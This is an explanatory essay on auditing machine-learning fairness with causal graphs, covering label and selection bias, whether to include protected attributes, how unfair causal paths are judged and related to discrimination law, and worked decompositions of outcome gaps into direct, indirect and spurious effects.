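The annotation disparity is a form of label bias, meaning error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two groups commit an offence in a given year, and the police record half the offenders in group A but a quarter of those in group B. The records then show offending rates of 10 percent and 5 percent. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rate group A as twice as risky, although the two groups offend at the same rate.

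Collecting more records does not help, because the police would miss the same proportions again. The auditor also cannot discover the error from the records, because the same 10 and 5 percent would appear if 20 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B offended and the police recorded half of the offenders in both. The model's scores would still be calibrated by group, since the calibration test compares them with the same faulty records. To decide whether there is an arrow from group to recording, the auditor needs outside evidence about how the police work.

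Label bias also undermines the common advice to give a model every available column. Suppose the same people offend every year, and the police have the same chance of recording them each time. Among people with no record from the first year, the figures are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual offenders | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| People the police will record next year | 5.6% | 3.9% |

A clean record is stronger evidence of innocence in group A, where the police catch more offenders. People with clean records in group A are therefore less likely to be offenders than those in group B, but more likely to get a record next year. Adding a column that reveals the group, such as police district, would improve the model's predictions of future records but worsen its predictions of offending. In the graph, the past record is a collider (district → past record ← offending), so holding it fixed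 makes district and offending correlated.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, turned this pattern into a rule. A feature should be left out if, among people with the same values of the other features, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The true outcome is missing, so applying the rule usually requires an assumption about it. The researchers used 25,918 felony cases with real rearrests and simulated reoffending. Leaving out the location of the arrest helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas reoffended less than people arrested elsewhere who had the same age and number of past arrests, but hurt when they assumed that those people reoffended sufficiently more.

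Health data allow a direct test because they can include both the true outcome and its substitute. Health systems choose patients for extra care using a commercial tool that predicts future medical costs. White patients have better access to care, so they tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of real patient data to train two models to predict costs, one with all 150 predictors and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

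For crime, researchers have to estimate the true outcome. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, divided the number of arrests by arrest rates from national surveys, so that 100 arrests at a rate of one-half would imply 200 offences. They distributed the missing offences among people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and scored those people on four risk tools in use. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than White people of similar age, the same sex and a similar arrest record. When the researchers matched people on estimated offences instead of arrest records, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. The larger figures depend on national arrest rates holding in Harris County and on how the researchers distributed the missing offences.

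Some evaluations of risk tools count only arrests for violent crimes, on the view that these reflect offending more accurately. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined racial differences in those arrests and still found a mismatch between rearrest and reoffending.

The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggest that auditors should check the label early. Label bias had a major effect on fairness across metrics, models and datasets, while adding more people from disadvantaged groups to the training data often brought little improvement. The paper advises practitioners to look for several possible target labels and evaluate each one.

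### When people are missing from the records

A dataset can mislead even if every entry in it is correct. Let the protected attribute X and a skill S be two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and suppose a record is kept only if at least one of them is 1. The four combinations are equally common at first:

| X | S | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | kept |
| 1 | 0 | kept |
| 0 | 1 | kept |
| 0 | 0 | lost |

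Among the kept records, S = 1 for half of the people with X = 1 and for everyone with X = 0. The groups are equally skilled, but the data contain a gap of 50 percentage points. This gap is selection bias, which arises because inclusion in the dataset is a collider (X → kept ← S) and analysing only the kept records conditions on it.

To show selection bias in a graph, the auditor can add a selection node with an arrow from everything that affects who appears in the data, as *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) does. The auditor should suspect selection bias when both the protected attribute and the outcome, or a cause of the outcome, lead to that node. In a hiring example from *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), most of the data come from labour union records. Political beliefs and being hired both affect union activism, so the records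 link beliefs to hiring even if the employer ignores beliefs. Selection can also produce any of the three mechanisms in medical images. For example, the unfair prevalence disparity in dermatology arises because only patients with access to a clinic appear in the data.

Lenders face the same problem because they see repayment only from applicants they approved. The coin flips could describe a lender that approves everyone in a favoured group (X = 1) but only the reliable applicants (S = 1) in the other group. If reliable applicants repay and the rest default, the recorded repayment rates will be 50 percent for the favoured group and 100 percent for the other. The lender's discrimination makes the disfavoured group look like better customers. A model trained on these records using only group membership would predict that all future applicants from the disfavoured group will repay, although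 half would default.

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, used causal graphs to work out what an auditor can recover from such records. The answer depends on how the lender made its decisions:

- If an algorithm decided using only recorded features, approved applicants with given features repay at the same rate as all applicants with those features. The auditor can therefore estimate that rate, but cannot learn how common the features are among all applicants.
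- If a loan officer also relied on something unrecorded that directly affects repayment, the auditor cannot recover even the repayment rate for given features, however many loans the data contain.

These results help only with kinds of applicants that the lender sometimes approved. In the coin-flip example, the lender never approved an unreliable applicant from the disfavoured group, so the records contain no information about whether such applicants would repay.

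A model can also meet a fairness criterion on the kept records and fail it on everyone else. Goel and colleagues removed people with low predicted chances of a good outcome from the COMPAS training data, left the test data complete, and applied a method designed to equalise the rate of favourable predictions between racial groups. The gap in that rate was about 2 percentage points on the incomplete training data and 27 on the complete test data. They also cite a classifier trained on New York police stops and adjusted to treat innocent people equally. In the city's general population, it would have wrongly targeted up to 20 percent of innocent white Hispanic people and 14 to 15 percent of innocent Black people, compared with 11 percent of innocent white non-Hispanic people. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that most methods for fair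 prediction do not account for outcomes missing in this way.

Some researchers are trying to detect selection from the data. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) presents a method that uses changes in causal mechanisms to tell selection from hidden confounding. Its synthetic tests used very strong selection, keeping only the top 15 percent of samples on a hidden collider, so they provide little evidence about milder cases. For most audits, someone who knows how people got into the records is a better source on selection than the data.

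### What to do with the protected attribute

After tracing the paths, the auditor has to decide whether the model should have the protected attribute as a feature. Cohausz and colleagues sort protected attributes into four classes and recommend an action for each. Their examples concern predicting whether a student will pass a course:

| Class | Paths to the outcome | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
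| Problematic | Direct, indirect or both, with effects in the same direction | Discrimination by ethnicity affects grades in the course | If the influence is unfair, remove the attribute, reduce its effect on any mediators, and monitor fairness metrics |
| Unproblematic | None | Gender affects height, and neither affects passing | Do nothing, or remove the attribute and the features it affects |
| Blocked | No causal path, but the attribute affects a feature that shares a cause with the outcome | Motivation affects results in two courses, and the professor of the earlier one discriminates by gender | Keep both the attribute and the affected feature and monitor fairness metrics, or remove both |
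| Opposing effects | Direct and indirect, with effects in opposite directions | The same two courses, but nobody recorded motivation | As for blocked |

Deleting the protected column, the obvious repair, can do harm in the blocked class. The path is gender → earlier course ← motivation → later course, and the earlier course is a collider that blocks it, so results in the later course are fair. A model that uses the earlier result conditions on the collider. Without the gender column, it cannot correct for the professor's discrimination and would underestimate the students whom the professor marked down in the earlier course. Removing the earlier result as well avoids this but may lose useful information about motivation.

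The opposing-effects class arises from the same situation when motivation is missing from the data. If the professor marked women down, women would be more motivated on average than men with the same result in the earlier course, and so more likely to pass the later one. In place of the missing variable, a discovery algorithm would draw a direct arrow from gender to the later course, with an effect in women's favour that cancels the indirect effect against them.

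Effects can also have opposite signs when no variable is missing. In the stylised university with α = −0.08, the graph was complete, and a real penalty on men cancelled an indirect advantage. An auditor who finds opposing effects therefore has to ask whether an unrecorded cause is plausible before treating the outcome as fair.

Algorithms often miss the two classes of attribute for which removing the column alone is risky. In the tests of background knowledge by Cohausz and colleagues, hill climbing with tiers identified about 67 percent of the blocked attributes and 35 percent of those with opposing effects. These percentages come from only three blocked attributes and four with opposing effects across all eight networks. When the algorithms misclassified an attribute, they often labeled it problematic, which would at least draw an auditor's attention to it.

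### Gaps that appear only in the model

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of the blocked case. A model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from the result of an earlier test. Half of the students of each sex have high musical aptitude. On the final test, 95 percent of high-aptitude students and 5 percent of low-aptitude students pass, so the pass rate is 50 percent for both sexes. The earlier test is biased because all high-aptitude men pass it but only 90 percent of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5 percent of each sex pass it.

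The best possible predictions, expressed as the chance of passing the final test, are:

| Students | Women, without sex as a feature | Men, without sex as a feature | Women, with sex as a feature | Men, with sex as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the earlier test | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Failed the earlier test | 9.5% | 9.5% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Everyone | 48.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

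(The paper's table gives 1 percent for men who failed, but the pass rates it states imply 5 percent.)

Without the sex column, the model introduces a 4-point gap that is not in the labels. Some high-aptitude women fail the test but no high-aptitude men do, so a failed test is weaker evidence of low aptitude for a woman than for a man. With the sex column, the model can account for this, and the gap disappears.

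Ashurst and colleagues define introduced total variation as the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the labels, which here is 4 − 0 = 4 points. They then prove when a graph allows even the best possible model to have a positive value. In general, it does so exactly when at least one feature meets two conditions:

- An open path joins the feature to the protected attribute.
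- The feature helps to predict the outcome, given the other features.

Many training objectives, including mean squared error and cross-entropy, reward a model for predicting the average outcome of people with the same features. Under these objectives, a model introduces a gap only if the protected attribute is also not a feature and remains connected to the outcome when all the features are held fixed. In the music example, sex is not a feature, and holding the earlier test fixed opens the path sex → earlier test ← aptitude → final test. Adding sex as a feature removes the incentive to introduce a gap.

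That guarantee does not cover yes-or-no predictions. If someone rounds the music predictions at 50 percent, everyone who passed the earlier test gets a "pass" and everyone else gets a "fail", with or without the sex column. The model predicts a pass for 47.5 percent of women and 52.5 percent of men. Rounding can enlarge a gap far more than this. In another example from the paper, 51 percent of mathematics graduates and 49 percent of statistics graduates pass a hiring test. Of these graduates, 80 percent of the men studied mathematics and 80 percent of the women studied statistics. The labels have a gap of 1.2 points between men and women, but a model that must predict pass or fail passes every mathematics graduate and fails every statistics graduate, which produces a gap of 60 points.

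Meeting the graphical conditions makes an introduced gap possible but not certain. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the general conditions and 1,000 that met the stricter ones. In the first set, where predictions were yes or no, the best predictor introduced a gap of more than 1 point in 20 percent of the models. In the second, where it predicted the average outcome, it did so in 16 percent. The theorems also assume that the predictor is optimal, and a poorly trained one may behave differently.

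Keeping the protected attribute also has drawbacks. Women who passed the earlier music test get a slightly lower prediction when the model includes sex (90.3 rather than 90.5 percent), which they could reasonably resent. The law may prevent a developer from using the attribute. Most importantly, keeping it only makes the gap in the predictions match the gap in the labels, so with the police records above, it would preserve the false difference between 10 and 5 percent.

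Removing the attribute does not reliably remove label bias either, because the model can shift the bias to another path. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers score job applicants and consider degrees in mathematics and statistics equally good, worth 5 points each, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men again make up 80 percent of the mathematicians and women 80 percent of the statisticians. A model trained on these scores with only the degree as a feature gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The average gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but all of it now comes through the degree, which contributed nothing to the gap in the reviewers' scores. An auditor who had accepted that path as fair in the training data would need to examine it again in the model.

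## Judging which causal paths are unfair

A causal graph shows the paths by which a protected attribute can affect an outcome, but neither the graph nor the data can show which paths are fair. In the first stylised university, the whole 14-point gap between women and men runs through department choice. Two auditors who agree on the graph and the data can therefore reach different results, reporting no unfairness if they judge that path fair and 14 points if they judge it unfair.

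### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced two labels that make such judgements explicit. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory. A proxy, in the paper's narrower sense, is a variable that the attribute influences and that the auditor thinks should not affect the decision, such as a name or the language a person speaks at home.

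Each label goes with a different default for the remaining paths. On the sceptical view, every directed path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call a path that fails this test "unresolved discrimination". On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, in which case they call it "potential proxy discrimination". It is only potential because a model can use the proxy to cancel the proxy's own influence on other features. A model is free of proxy discrimination if an intervention on the proxy never changes the distribution of its predictions:

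P(prediction | do(proxy = p)) = P(prediction | do(proxy = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Leaving the proxy out of the model is enough to achieve this if the proxy influences none of the other features.

Under the sceptical view, an auditor who accepts no resolving variables rules out every directed path from the attribute to the decision. This is a causal counterpart of demographic parity, although rates can still differ between groups because of confounders. If the auditor accepts only the actual outcome as a resolving variable, the result is a causal counterpart of equalised odds.

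The two defaults can lead to opposite verdicts on the same path. Suppose race affects postcode, postcode affects exam results through the local school, and exam results affect university admission. If postcode is a proxy and exam results are resolving, the path passes the sceptical test and fails the benevolent one. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) would accept the path, because it treats one "explaining" variable anywhere along a path as sufficient justification. That may suit an audit of the university, but the importance of exams could hardly excuse the effect of postcode in an audit of the school system.

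### One variable, two accounts

Department choice, postcode and hours worked can each take either label:

| Path | Account that accepts it | Account that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → department → admission | Applicants choose their subject, and some departments have more places per applicant | Schools steered girls away from the mathematics that the easier departments required |
| Race → postcode → hiring | An ambulance station needs staff who live nearby | Housing discrimination shaped where people live, and most jobs do not depend on it |
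| Sex → hours worked → income | People who work longer do more and earn more | Many women work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care |

Kilbertus and colleagues treat department choice at Berkeley as a resolving variable. Binkyte and colleagues treat home address as a proxy in hiring, but accept a record of community service as a reason to prefer a candidate.

Hours worked is harder to classify. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) point out that the same variable can be a legitimate mediator in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. Both accounts can be true of the same person, such as a woman who works 25 hours a week because she cares for a sick parent. An audit of her employer's hourly pay could reasonably accept the path through hours worked, since she does work those hours and the employer did not cause her parent's illness.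 A lender that trains a model on incomes like those in the Adult dataset has less reason to accept it, because the model would lower her credit score for her care duties.

The Adult dataset records working hours but not care duties, so a graph of its columns makes hours look like a purely individual choice. If the data included care duties, the auditor could draw them as a separate cause of hours and reject only the path that runs through them. Education has the same problem, since Adult records how much schooling people had but not what schooling was open to them.

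### How the paths map onto discrimination law

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the paths to two doctrines of US law. Disparate treatment, which corresponds to the direct path, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, which corresponds to the indirect and spurious paths, arises when a neutral-looking practice, such as a test or a residence rule, harms one group more than another. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity, which in the graph means allowing the path through the variable the practice uses. A university that favoured men directly would be liable for disparate treatment, but if the gap ran through department choice, the question would be whether the university could justify it.

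The direct path matches a test that the Supreme Court stated in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination. Courts applying the test "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the same case to show that the result depends on which other variable is held fixed. An employer had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. In a graph, holding the majority's variable, "attracted to men", fixed reveals a direct effect of sex. That effect disappears when the dissenters' variable, "attracted to the same sex", is held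 fixed instead.

The mapping is loose in other places too:

- **Mixed motives.** Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, note that Title VII also covers decisions in which sex or race was a "motivating factor" alongside others. An employer could therefore break the law by rejecting a woman partly for her sex, even if she lacked a required licence and would have lost the job anyway.
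- **Intent.** An employer that chose postcode in order to exclude a racial group would be discriminating deliberately, but the graph would show only an indirect path. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) finds that existing definitions variously depend on statistical association, causal effect or intention, and concludes that no single definition is clearly right.
- **Confounders.** Binkyte and colleagues exclude spurious paths from discrimination altogether. A disparate-impact claim has no such limit, since a practice can harm one group more than another whether or not group membership caused the difference.
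- **Context.** Business necessity belongs to a practice in a particular job, so a variable that is resolving for an ambulance station may be a proxy for a call centre.

### Enforcement in 2026

US federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact, although Title VII still provides for it. An executive order of April 2025 directed them away from the doctrine. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then decided to close every pending charge based solely on disparate impact, according to the law firm Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* (2025). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has also cut many of the statisticians and labour economists who help build such cases against AI hiring tools.

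In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. The opinion does not bind private employers. A month later the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, which record the make-up of workforces by race and sex. It also planned to rescind parts of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

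In the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, the government is moving from the sceptical default to the benevolent one. The Uniform Guidelines set out how an employer can show that a test with unequal results is related to the job. The Justice Department's opinion instead treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related". Former EEOC leaders dispute this standard, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has enforced both doctrines for years without finding a conflict between them, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence only one justice signed.

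Auditors still have reason to examine indirect paths. Private plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims without the EEOC, according to another National Law Review article. Some local rules also require bias audits regardless of what the federal agencies do. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the agencies' new rules still allow statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

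The European Union sets out its test in directives. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant has shown facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must disprove it. But Binkyte and colleagues warn that the opacity of AI systems can keep claimants from getting the evidence they need.

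### Whether race and sex can be causes

Both the path labels and the *Bostock* test assume that one can imagine changing a person's race or sex while leaving everything else the same. Critics had long objected that nobody can make such a change. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model is the wrong model of discrimination. Calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so a causal effect alone cannot establish discrimination. Critics and auditors would also need an account of the social practices that make up the category of race or sex, and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given those practices.

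Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct this argument at causal graphs. Using a causal graph requires assuming modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. In the stylised university, this lets an analyst make men and women choose departments alike while leaving any direct advantage of being a man unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially. If that association vanished, sex would be a different social category, and the analyst could not assume that admissions staff would respond to it as before.

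Their clearest example is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection of Christ. Modularity implies that if all Catholics attended Saturday services at a temple instead, "Catholic" would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. But these practices and beliefs help make up Catholicism, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up water, rather than being effects that come after it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass without making Mass independent of Catholicism as a social category.

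A second example concerns why direct discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes acts irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but the act lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social significance. They would gain it if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The direct effect of sex is thus a serious wrong because of the patterns shown in a graph as indirect effects, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see little justification for separating direct from indirect effects.

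If the objection is right, equal admission rates within departments do not show that sex played no part in admissions, because department choice may itself be part of what sex is. The objection does not affect the rates themselves, which are facts on any theory of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a category, but they do not offer a way to use such a diagram to calculate shares of a gap.

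*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) extends the criticism to counterfactuals about individuals. These include the ones behind counterfactual fairness, a training rule that requires a prediction to stay the same if the person's protected attribute had been different. The paper considers the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To evaluate it, a developer has to say what being Latina is. Sceptics about race deny that there is any such property to change. Constructivists tie race to history and power, which a developer cannot change for one person. Changing a single attribute fits best with the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

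The developer also has to say which imagined Nora is most similar to the real one. The imagined Nora might have the same school and address, or the school and address she would probably have had as a white applicant. This choice can determine whether the sentence is true. A causal graph encodes one choice, which reflects the viewpoint of whoever drew it.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that an experimenter can change what a recruiter believes about an applicant's race, even though nobody can change the race itself. In an experiment that Mossé and colleagues discuss, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend that auditors test models in a similar way, by intervening on a concrete proxy such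 as a name.

An auditor can manipulate how decision-makers perceive an applicant's race, and random assignment rules out differences in qualifications. But this design leaves out everything that happened before the decision, including how applicants got their qualifications. The result is also harder to interpret than it seems. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about class and criminal record. If researchers hold those beliefs fixed, they remove part of what perceiving race involves. Otherwise, the measured effect includes those beliefs. Choosing between these designs requires a view about which applicants deserve equal treatment.

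Decision-makers may also see the same facts differently depending on a person's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe an experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black than when he was white. The finding that employers treated matching résumés differently stands despite these objections, but a null result is weaker evidence of fairness, because a tool that ignores names may still penalise other things tied to race.

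A different reply, which Mossé and colleagues credit to Sen and Wasow (2016), treats race as a "bundle of sticks". The auditor gives each component, such as skin colour, name, neighbourhood or schooling, its own place in the graph and studies it separately. This makes the interventions precise and can show which component produces a gap, but it doesn't give a single answer to whether race caused the outcome. The components may also depend on one another for their meaning. A recruiter may interpret a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, differently under the name Greg than under the name Jamal.

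Mossé and colleagues try to treat race as a single cause while also keeping its constituents. They compare race to the colour red. A bird trained to peck at red things will peck at crimson and scarlet but not at cyan or turquoise. An object can't change from red to blue without changing shade, yet "red" still explains the pecking, because every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect. They put race in one causal model and its constituents in another, with a rule that translates between them. Modularity then has to hold only within each model, so it no longer matters that changing race means changing its constituents.

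This supports the ordinary claim that race caused worse treatment without assuming that race is separate from everything around it. But it requires different ways of changing race to have roughly the same effect, which is a demanding condition. Suppose changing Greg to Jamal on a résumé lowers the callback rate by 4 percentage points, but changing Harvard to Howard lowers it by 1. "The effect of race" then has no single value until someone decides how to weight the two changes, and Mossé and colleagues accept that the weighting depends on what makes discrimination wrong. If an altered résumé describes very few real people, someone also has to argue that the comparison matters.

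None of the replies gives an auditor a neutral way to change race alone. It is therefore safer to report "the effect of changing the name on the application" than "the effect of race", and to argue separately that the name's effect is evidence of discrimination.

### Who decides, and what to record

Binkyte and colleagues ask experts in the field to sort mediators into explaining variables and proxies. Experts can say whether a job needs long hours, but that does not settle whether an employer may fairly penalise carers. In Zanna and colleagues' approach, analysts document the graph and its assumptions, while domain experts, auditors, lawyers and the people affected help judge which paths to allow. The institution then decides separately, so that nobody mistakes its decision for a result of the analysis. An organisation under audit benefits from classing its own criteria as explaining variables,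 which is a good reason not to let it choose the labels alone.

Zanna and colleagues propose a form called the Causal Card, which records a disputed classification alongside the finding. Kasirzadeh and Smart supply questions for the record, such as which conception of race the developers adopted and why, whom they consulted, and what they lost by turning race into a variable. The record should also separate disputes about fairness from doubts about the graph's arrows, because better data may resolve those doubts but cannot establish whether a path is acceptable.

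The most useful entry for a disputed path gives the result under each label, the reasons for that label, and who holds them. For the stylised university, it might read: "The disputed path is sex → department → admission. The admissions office labels it fair because applicants choose their departments. Under that label, the unfair gap is 0 points. Student representatives label it unfair because schools steer girls away from science. Under that label, the unfair gap is 14 points."

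## Measuring how much each path contributes

In the first stylised university, the whole gap ran along one path, but most real gaps run along several. An auditor who accepts some paths and rejects others needs to know how many percentage points each contributes. The usual method is to turn one group into the other in steps, changing one kind of path at a time, and record how much the outcome rate changes at each step.

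### From one group's rate to the other's

An invented loan file shows how this works. X is 0 for women and 1 for men. The confounder Z is 1 for applicants aged 40 or over, the mediator W is 1 for applicants with a permanent job, and Y is 1 if the lender approves the loan. Sixty percent of the men are 40 or over, but only 40 percent of the women. Two equations give the other rates:

P(W = 1) = 0.3 + 0.2X + 0.2Z

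P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.05X + 0.1Z + 0.4W

The lender approves 55.8 percent of the men and 39.2 percent of the women, a raw gap of 16.6 points. Three changes lead from the women's rate to the men's:

| Age mix | Share with permanent jobs at each age | Lender's approval rates | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Women's | Women's | 39.2% |
| Women's | Women's | Men's | 44.2% |
| Women's | Men's | Men's | 52.2% |
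| Men's | Men's | Men's | 55.8% |

Treating the women as the lender treats men adds 5.0 points, which is the direct part of the gap. Giving them men's chances of a permanent job adds another 8.0 points, the indirect part. The remaining 3.6 points are spurious because they come from the difference in age, which sex did not cause.

The two middle rates are counterfactual. Write Y(x1) for the outcome a person would have if X were x1, and W(x0) for the mediators they would have if X were x0. Y(x1, W(x0)) is then the outcome if the lender treated the person as x1 while their mediators stayed as they would be under x0. Plečko and Bareinboim define the three effects as differences between such rates:

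DE(x0→x1 | x0) = P(Y(x1, W(x0)) | x0) − P(Y(x0) | x0)

IE(x1→x0 | x0) = P(Y(x1, W(x0)) | x0) − P(Y(x1) | x0)

SE(x1→x0) = P(Y(x1) | x0) − P(Y(x1) | x1)

We average outcomes over the people who meet the condition after the bar. For the direct and indirect effects, these are the people who are actually x0, here the women. The spurious effect compares two groups of people with X set to the same value for both, so it can come only from differences that X did not cause.

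The identity that links these effects to the raw gap takes three lines:

raw gap = P(Y | x1) − P(Y | x0)

= P(Y(x1) | x1) − P(Y(x0) | x0)

= DE(x0→x1 | x0) − IE(x1→x0 | x0) − SE(x1→x0)

The second line holds because someone who is already x1 has the outcome they would have under x1. Substituting the definitions confirms the third line, because each of the two middle rates appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel.

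The direct effect measures a change from women to men. The other two effects are subtracted because they measure a change from men to women, which makes them negative in the loan file: 5.0 − (−8.0) − (−3.6) = 16.6. Researchers often flip the last two signs before reporting, so that the three contributions can be added.

The auditor can now use these figures and the judgements about fairness to calculate the unfair part of the gap. It is 5.0 points if age and job are both acceptable grounds, and 13.0 points if only age is.

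### Computing the effects from records

Every rate in the table comes from one formula, which Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, states in general form:

P(Y(a, W(b)) | c) = Σ_z,w P(y | a, z, w) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)

The letters a, b and c stand for the groups that supply the approval rates, the mediators and the confounders, respectively. In the second row of the table, a is men and both b and c are women. Men under 40 have a 25 percent chance of approval without a permanent job and 65 percent with one. Since 30 percent of women under 40 have permanent jobs, their approval rate would be 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 65 = 37 percent. The same calculation for older women gives 55 percent. Weighting the two rates by the share of women in each age group gives 0.6 × 37 + 0.4 × 55 = 44.2 percent.

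Subtracting one rate from another gives a formula for each contribution:

direct = Σ_z,w [P(y | x1, z, w) − P(y | x0, z, w)] × P(w | x0, z) × P(z | x0)

indirect = Σ_z,w P(y | x1, z, w) × [P(w | x1, z) − P(w | x0, z)] × P(z | x0)

spurious = Σ_z P(y | x1, z) × [P(z | x1) − P(z | x0)]

All of these quantities are ordinary frequencies in the data. They equal the causal effects only under the standard fairness model, which rules out, for example, a hidden common cause of having a permanent job and getting a loan.

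The spurious formula also counts influences that start at a confounder and pass through a mediator. Being 40 or over raises the chance of approval by 10 points directly and by another 8 because older applicants more often have permanent jobs (0.2 × 0.4). The share of applicants who are 40 or over is 20 points higher among men than among women, so the spurious effect is 3.6 points (0.2 × 18). An auditor who objects to the use of job status should know that 1.6 of these points (0.2 × 8) also pass through it.

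Counting works for two-valued variables but not for a file with exact ages and hundreds of diagnoses. For such data, Plečko fits one model that predicts the outcome and others that predict group membership. The "doubly robust" version corrects the outcome model's predictions using its errors on real people, giving more weight to people who represent many others. It fits the models on one part of the data, computes the effects on the rest, then swaps the parts, so no model is applied to records it was fitted on.

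### When the steps interact

The loan file was built so that the order of the steps does not matter. Suppose instead that a permanent job adds 40 points to a man's chance of approval but only 30 to a woman's. The total effect of sex among the women is now 16.8 points, and there are two ways to split it:

| Order of the changes | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's treatment, then jobs | 8.8 | 8.0 |
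| Jobs, then lender's treatment | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Average of the two | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The lender's favouritism towards men is larger for applicants with permanent jobs, so it contributes more when the women are first given men's jobs. Neither order is more correct. Plečko and Bareinboim propose reporting the average of the two results, which treats the two groups symmetrically. Reporting the result for each order as well would show how much the order matters.

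The same problem arises when an auditor divides the indirect part among several mediators. Berarducci and colleagues switch the mediators from one group's values to the other's one at a time, in causal order, and credit each with the change it produces. They prove that the order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of one another given the protected attribute and the confounders. Occupation and working hours are unlikely to be independent in this way.

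The identity can also help check published figures. Plečko and Bareinboim analyse a pay gap of $14,000 a year between male and female US government employees, using 2018 census data. They report a direct effect of $9,980, an indirect effect of $5,126 (which they mislabel as direct) and a spurious effect of −$1,675. With these values, their identity gives a total gap of $16,781. Reversing the sign of the spurious effect gives $13,431, and estimation error could explain the remaining difference, so a sign error is likely.

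### Two answers from the Adult dataset

Berarducci and colleagues' tests of their automated tool, FAIRMIND, show how strongly a decomposition depends on the graph. They ran it twice on a revised version of the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute and low income as the outcome. The first graph used education as the confounder and weekly working hours, in 20-hour bands, as the mediator. The second dropped education, used family relationship and native country as confounders, and added occupation as a mediator.

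| | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct | about 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Indirect and spurious together | about 3 points | 17.9 points |

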